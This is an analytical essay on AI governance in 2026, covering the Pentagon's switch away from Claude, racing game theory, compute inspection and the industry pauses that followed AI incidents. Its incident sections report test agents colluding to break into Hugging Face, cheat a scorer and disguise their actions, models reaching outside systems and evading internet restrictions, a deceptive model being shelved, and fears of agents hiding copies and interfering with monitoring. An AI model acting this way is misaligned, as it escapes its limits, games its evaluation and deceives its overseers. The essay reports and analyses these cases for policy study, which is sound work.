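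Some staff delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle, and others went back to searching data by hand in Excel. But Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10 and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The replacement therefore took about seven months, a month longer than ordered but much less than the more pessimistic estimates.

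It is less certain that the substitutes were as good. Sankar said the change had no operational impact, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, but both had reasons to say so. In March a contractor had complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave inconsistent answers to the same query. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in June, while allied intelligence agencies were warning that AI could soon speed up cyberattacks. The alternatives improved during the year, so the early complaints and the later praise may both have been accurate.

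The Pentagon could replace Claude because three other American companies sold frontier models. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, though it soon added limits on surveillance after a public backlash. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's restraint also caused the Pentagon several months of disruption.

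If a single company's model carried out an AI attack, the Pentagon could probably suspend that model in the same way. But if investigators thought every frontier model might behave similarly, its substitute would be older software and many more analysts. Michael now calls relying on one model a mistake and wants several. Having several makes it easier to give up any one of them, but not to give up AI altogether.

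The military could get more from AI than it does now. One official told Vincent of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because the Pentagon's unclassified portal did not let staff build agents. As the military makes better use of AI, it will have more to lose from a halt.

The dispute also suggests that armies may see safety limits as defects. Michael feared that a model might stop working in the middle of a mission, and the appeals court that ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 took that danger seriously. The ruling may not stand, because 17 former officials have asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

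### When two rivals would both rather wait

Carlsmith gives an example of two countries, here called A and B, that could each rush to build superintelligence. If A builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent. If B does, it is 60 percent. If neither rushes, it is 10 percent.

What A should do also depends on how much it values the world that follows. Carlsmith gives no figures for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose A values a world it leads at 100, a world B leads at 40, a world that neither dominates at 70, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. A's expected results are:

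| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| A rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) / 2 = 33 |

Country A does better by rushing if country B rushes and by holding back if B holds back, and the same is true for B if it has similar preferences. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. An ordinary arms race can work like that because a new weapon mainly endangers the enemy, whereas here a country that rushes also endangers itself.

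Restraint can still collapse in a stag hunt, even though both sides fear the technology. A has to choose without knowing what B will do. If q is the chance that B holds back, A should hold back only when

63q + 16(1 − q) > 50q + 33(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 17/30, or about 57 percent. If A is less confident than that, it will rush, although it would prefer that both waited. B may expect this and rush first. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will defect can be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

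The game would become a prisoner's dilemma if A valued the shared world at only 50. Mutual restraint would then be worth 45 to A, which is less than the 50 from rushing alone but more than the 33 from a race. A would also rush against a restrained rival if it thought its own project carried a risk below 37 percent.

A race could also be more dangerous than the table assumes. If both projects finished and each could independently cause extinction, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. If the two countries were equally likely to lead afterwards, a race would be worth 0.2 × 70 = 14 to A. That is less than the 16 A would get by letting B rush alone, so A should hold back whatever B does.

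Carlsmith acknowledges that leaders may not reason this way. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless and see no point in an agreement.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement would need inspections so that each side could be confident the other was complying. In Barnett's plan, governments would have to know where AI chips are, what the data centres holding them are doing, and whether anyone is carrying out a training run above the limit.

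New chips are the easiest to track because few factories and suppliers are involved in making them. Existing chips are harder to find because smugglers leave no formal records, and governments might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Even a country that had declared all its chips would struggle to prove that it had no others.

Inside a data centre, inspectors would need to tell training from inference without learning too many secrets. A cheater might also split one large run across many small sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the resulting data traffic, though a skilled cheater might disguise it. Military and civilian AI can use the same chips, which are spreading through the economy. Vaynman and Volpe found arms control hardest when a technology combines these two features.

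Inspection also gets harder each year because better methods reduce the computation that training needs. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. The table shows how many it would take later, at three rates of improvement from Barnett's range of estimates, if the type of chip and the length of the training run stayed the same.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
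|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | fewer than 1 |

Hiding 100,000 chips means hiding an enormous building and its power supply, while 100 chips fit in a small building. If violations come to need fewer chips, inspections that would catch almost all of them in the first year might miss many in the third. Both sides would know this, so they could lose the confidence that restraint requires even if neither had cheated or planned to.

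Barnett suggests interviewing scientists regularly to check that they obey the plan's limits on research. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a secret project recruited them. Their scarcity would no longer help reveal secret projects once AI could do the research itself.

After an attack, a country could promise to delete the model responsible but could not prove to a rival that no copy remained.

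### Diplomacy in late 2026

By early December 2026, none of the main diplomatic steps had limited which models a country could train. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States and China did not sign.

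China's proposed export controls would be legally binding, but they would restrict the spread of AI more than its development. The draft of October 16 covers 23 technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it exempts technology that is already public and does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites or apps. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. But such controls could also protect a country's lead, like Britain's old bans on exporting machinery.

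The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

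The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even a written commitment might change little, since the Minab strike would have complied with it if Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision.

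Britain's plan is still a proposal. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

### Whether an attack would unite rivals

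The early history of nuclear weapons supports both the hope that an AI attack would bring rivals together and the fear that it would speed up their race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe find that the shock of the atomic bomb made radical proposals respectable for a few years. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States proposed a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946.

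An attack by AI could have a similar effect. Both countries would see rushing as more dangerous, and each would know that the other had seen the same evidence. In the example, A needs to be only 57 percent confident that B will hold back, and an attack that frightened both governments might be enough to give A that confidence. The attacker would also belong to neither side, unlike the atomic bomb, which was one side's weapon.

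But the Baruch Plan failed. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Growing tension, secrecy and domestic politics also weakened the early support. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If the country with the best AI proposed a halt straight after an attack, its rival might suspect it of trying to preserve its lead.

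An attack would also show how powerful the technology had become. Governments would want better AI to defend themselves, and each might blame a rival's carelessness and conclude that its own project was safer. In the example, a country that lowered its estimate of its own risk from 50 to 30 percent would rush even if it were sure its rival would wait.

A joint halt would depend largely on whether both governments believed that an AI system had acted on its own. An attack on one country's power grid by a model from the other could look just like an ordinary act of war, and investigators might need weeks to establish whether the model had acted alone. If the victim retaliated or began a crash programme before then, the evidence would come too late to support a halt. The incident channel announced in September could matter most in the first days after an attack, if both governments used it and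 believed what they heard.

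## What followed the AI incidents of 2026, and how a larger attack would differ

In 2026 AI systems broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, and the companies that built them paused some of their work. The harm was small compared with a reactor accident or an oil spill. But these pauses are the closest thing so far to restraint after an AI attack, and most have known dates.

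### The break-in at Hugging Face and later disclosures

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found that the activity leading up to the break-in began in May, and that the main attack started on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13 (Fortune, 2026).

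Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the attack for two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat undetected. Some sacrificed their own tasks to help the others, and in about 7 percent of the records an agent tried to disguise what it was doing.

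The agents deliberately escaped their restrictions, but they were apparently trying to do well in a test and had no plan to overpower people. The incident was therefore a mild AI attack at most.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached real outside systems because the test network was misconfigured, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

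On September 20 another OpenAI agent got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI considered this less serious than the July attack. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major developers.

### The pauses and what ended them

The table lists the main halts and delays. It begins with an earlier example, Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023.

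| Measure | Began | Ended | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | End of March 2023 | April 28, 2023 | About 4 weeks | OpenAI met privacy conditions |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Summer 2026 | By August 18 | 2 weeks | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 | October 1 | 11 days | Training moved offline |
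| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported September 28 | Mid-November | About 7 weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 6 weeks | Still in force in early December |

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT after a leak of users' data. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service after explaining how it used people's data, giving them a way to object and adding an age check. Lifting the halt was mostly justified, and safety rules replaced it. The block was easy to get around with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

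OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restraint that followed the July attack. The company first stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let jobs resume one at a time as they met new security requirements. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

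OpenAI was soon selling a more powerful model, Astra, the first it had rated as having "Critical" hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, set out the safeguards for the release. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling staff that rival companies might agree on a joint pause.

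After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the training run involved, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Its conditions for resuming were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further (Prokerala, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). ChatGPT kept running, so the public lost nothing. Training resumed on October 1 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). OpenAI apparently did not announce this until October 23 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so for three weeks outsiders could not tell whether the pause was still in force.

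Both of OpenAI's pauses ended after it had made specific changes, so they look more like justified lifting than erosion. But the September incident came only about a month after the first pause and exposed a gap that the summer's security work had missed. OpenAI had judged the run safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The monitoring worked better, raising an alarm within 15 minutes that reached a person three minutes later, according to 千龙网. The August repairs were therefore real but incomplete, as one would expect if a company were in a hurry to resume.

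The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI never released that model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The substitute was the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about seven weeks later. A company loses little by giving up one model if a better one is nearly ready. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra was justified if it passed the tests that its predecessor failed.

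### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic's delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

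The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reports that the group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The delay may still be useful if it makes the next model harder to steal.

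Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. Lifland's estimates are similar, but both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

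Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Such a good substitute makes the rule easy to obey but also limits what it achieves. A factory that switched to a good CFC replacement stopped releasing CFCs, whereas researchers who use last month's AI to build next month's are still moving towards the danger.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the pretraining delay is a sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, because someone inside the company would probably expose it. Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's records.

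### What has outlasted the pauses

The safety rules introduced since July have outlasted the halts, as safety rules did after the Gulf oil spill. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order.

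Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. It now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Under the procedure adopted in August, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. The system relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always accurately describe what the model is trying to do (Fortune, 2026).

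OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass this on to customers. The August pause lasted two weeks, about 4 percent of a year, so over a full year the monitoring could use more computing than the pause left idle. OpenAI has nevertheless kept the monitoring and ended the pause. A company in a close race can make up for monitoring by buying more computing, but that would not recover the weeks lost to a pause.

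Outside assessment is another lasting change. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that the company began in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So some of the promised restraint weakened before it took effect. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to do so.

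OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI describes a complete safety case, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal.

State laws will outlast the pauses too, but they were not a response to the incidents. California's SB 53 has required published safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its governor signed that law in July, the month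 of the break-in, so legislators probably wrote it with other dangers in mind.

### What five months can show

This record is weak evidence of whether restraint on AI erodes. The pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic meant them to be short, so their length reflects the companies' plans more than how quickly alarm faded. Five months is also too short a time to tell whether alarm is fading. Among American homeowners, take-up of flood insurance was still rising a year after a flood.

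If anything, restraint grew during the autumn. In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry must improve AI more slowly, and by November Anthropic had postponed its own training. Amodei attributed the change partly to how fast AI had been advancing since the summer. The repeated incidents may also have helped, much as the yearly return of the ozone hole kept that danger in people's minds.

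By the original claim, the training pauses could have lasted a long time, because the public lost almost nothing from them. They ended quickly, probably because the companies that could end them were losing ground to rivals every week. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research deliberately.

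### Whether July was a warning shot

A *warning shot* is an AI incident serious enough to alert people to a greater danger, but one they can still recover from. Cotra considers the July attack a major warning shot and fears it may be the last. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent cheating by editing a test or looking up answers. Cotra feels that the July attack was more than halfway from those cases to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company.

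Cotra worries that agents may soon be able to run hidden copies of themselves within a company, interfere with its monitoring and recruit each new generation of models. She thinks the most capable agents will probably be able to start doing this within about six months. The July agents did not try very hard to hide from people, because they were focused on an automated scorer. Later agents might try harder, and then people would get no clear warning.

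Readers of Cotra's post disagreed about what the incident showed. One wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. Another thought OpenAI's precautions were lacking and asked why it had not run the tests on computers with no internet connection. OpenAI has since fixed much of the weak security, but better isolation will only delay another incident if the underlying problem was what the agents were trying to do. Cotra's evidence supports that explanation, because the agents cooperated over several days to deceive the scorer, although better security might still have stopped the break-in.

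People who take the danger seriously also disagree about how much restraint is needed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are large, and Amodei thinks developers can make it safe. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If China refused, Lifland would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid falling behind.

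They disagree mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks that many years are needed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants to stop, and compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

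An attack with many victims could change some of these positions. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. A pause that is politically impossible today might also become possible, as radical plans for controlling nuclear weapons did after 1945.

### Why restraint might last longer after a larger attack

If an attack killed many people, a government would probably impose the halt. That would remove one of the main reasons this year's pauses were short, because a company would not lose ground to domestic rivals that also had to stop. It could still lose ground to foreign rivals. An official who ended the halt would also risk being blamed for the next attack.

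The halt might also be harder to end, with good reason, because the fault could be harder to fix. In September OpenAI took 11 days to close a gap in its network and test the result. If investigators traced a deadly attack to the goals a model had acquired in training, no comparable repair would exist. Even after the September incident, OpenAI decided not to restart the training run involved, although that run already penalised such escapes, and planned a new one with more work on alignment.

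Many deaths would also cause more dread than a break-in at a software company. Dread may add less time than one would expect, however. In the model introduced at the start, the length of restraint depends on the logarithm of felt danger. Suppose felt danger fades at a rate of 0.10 a year and the cost of restraint grows at 0.4. An attack that frightens people ten times as much then prolongs restraint by

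ln(10) / (0.10 + 0.4) ≈ 4.6 years.

If the cost stayed flat, the same attack would add about 23 years.

A danger that grows with capability could do more to prolong restraint, perhaps indefinitely, as long as people notice that it is growing. New incidents would show them, especially if each were more serious than the last. But the agents that Cotra fears most would cause few such incidents.

Public opinion already favours slower development. In October, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (cited in Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).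 A government that imposed a halt would therefore not have to persuade most voters that the danger was real.

These polls don't measure what people would give up, and demand for Astra was heavy in the same month. Existing worry could even shorten the reaction, because an attack that confirms what people already fear may alarm them only briefly, as a large storm seems to have done inside the official flood zone. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This difference could make a shared halt harder to sustain.

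### Why it might fade anyway

Arguments over blame could shorten a halt. Anthropic's incidents involved both a badly configured network and models that ignored evidence that their targets were real, so people could blame either the testers or the models. After a larger attack, the developer's rivals would have a reason to blame its carelessness, because then only that company would need to stop. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, including the agents' motives and how training produced those motives. Such investigations would make an attack harder to explain away, but they could also trace it to a fault that developers can fix.

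People may also get used to AI incidents. September's pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and one reader of Cotra's post wrote that the July attack had not come as a surprise. If dozens of incidents do little harm, the public may come to expect little harm from the next one and treat incidents as a normal part of the technology. American homeowners did not get used to floods, but those floods did serious damage each time. People would probably not dismiss an AI attack with many victims either.

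The need for defence may be the strongest pressure to resume, because AI could be part of the remedy for an AI attack, whereas nobody needs another reactor to contain the damage from a reactor accident. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes the industry will slow down, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). But in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he also says the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time, and adds that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness."

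Amodei likewise expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built or misused AI, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell such models, but the argument doesn't depend on their interests, because governments would want the best available tools to find an escaped system that was still running.

Existing models could do some of that work, so a halt on training need not leave a country undefended at first. If attackers or foreign rivals obtained better models during the halt, defenders would push harder for an exemption to train stronger models. A model good enough to stop sophisticated attacks would probably also be good enough to carry them out.
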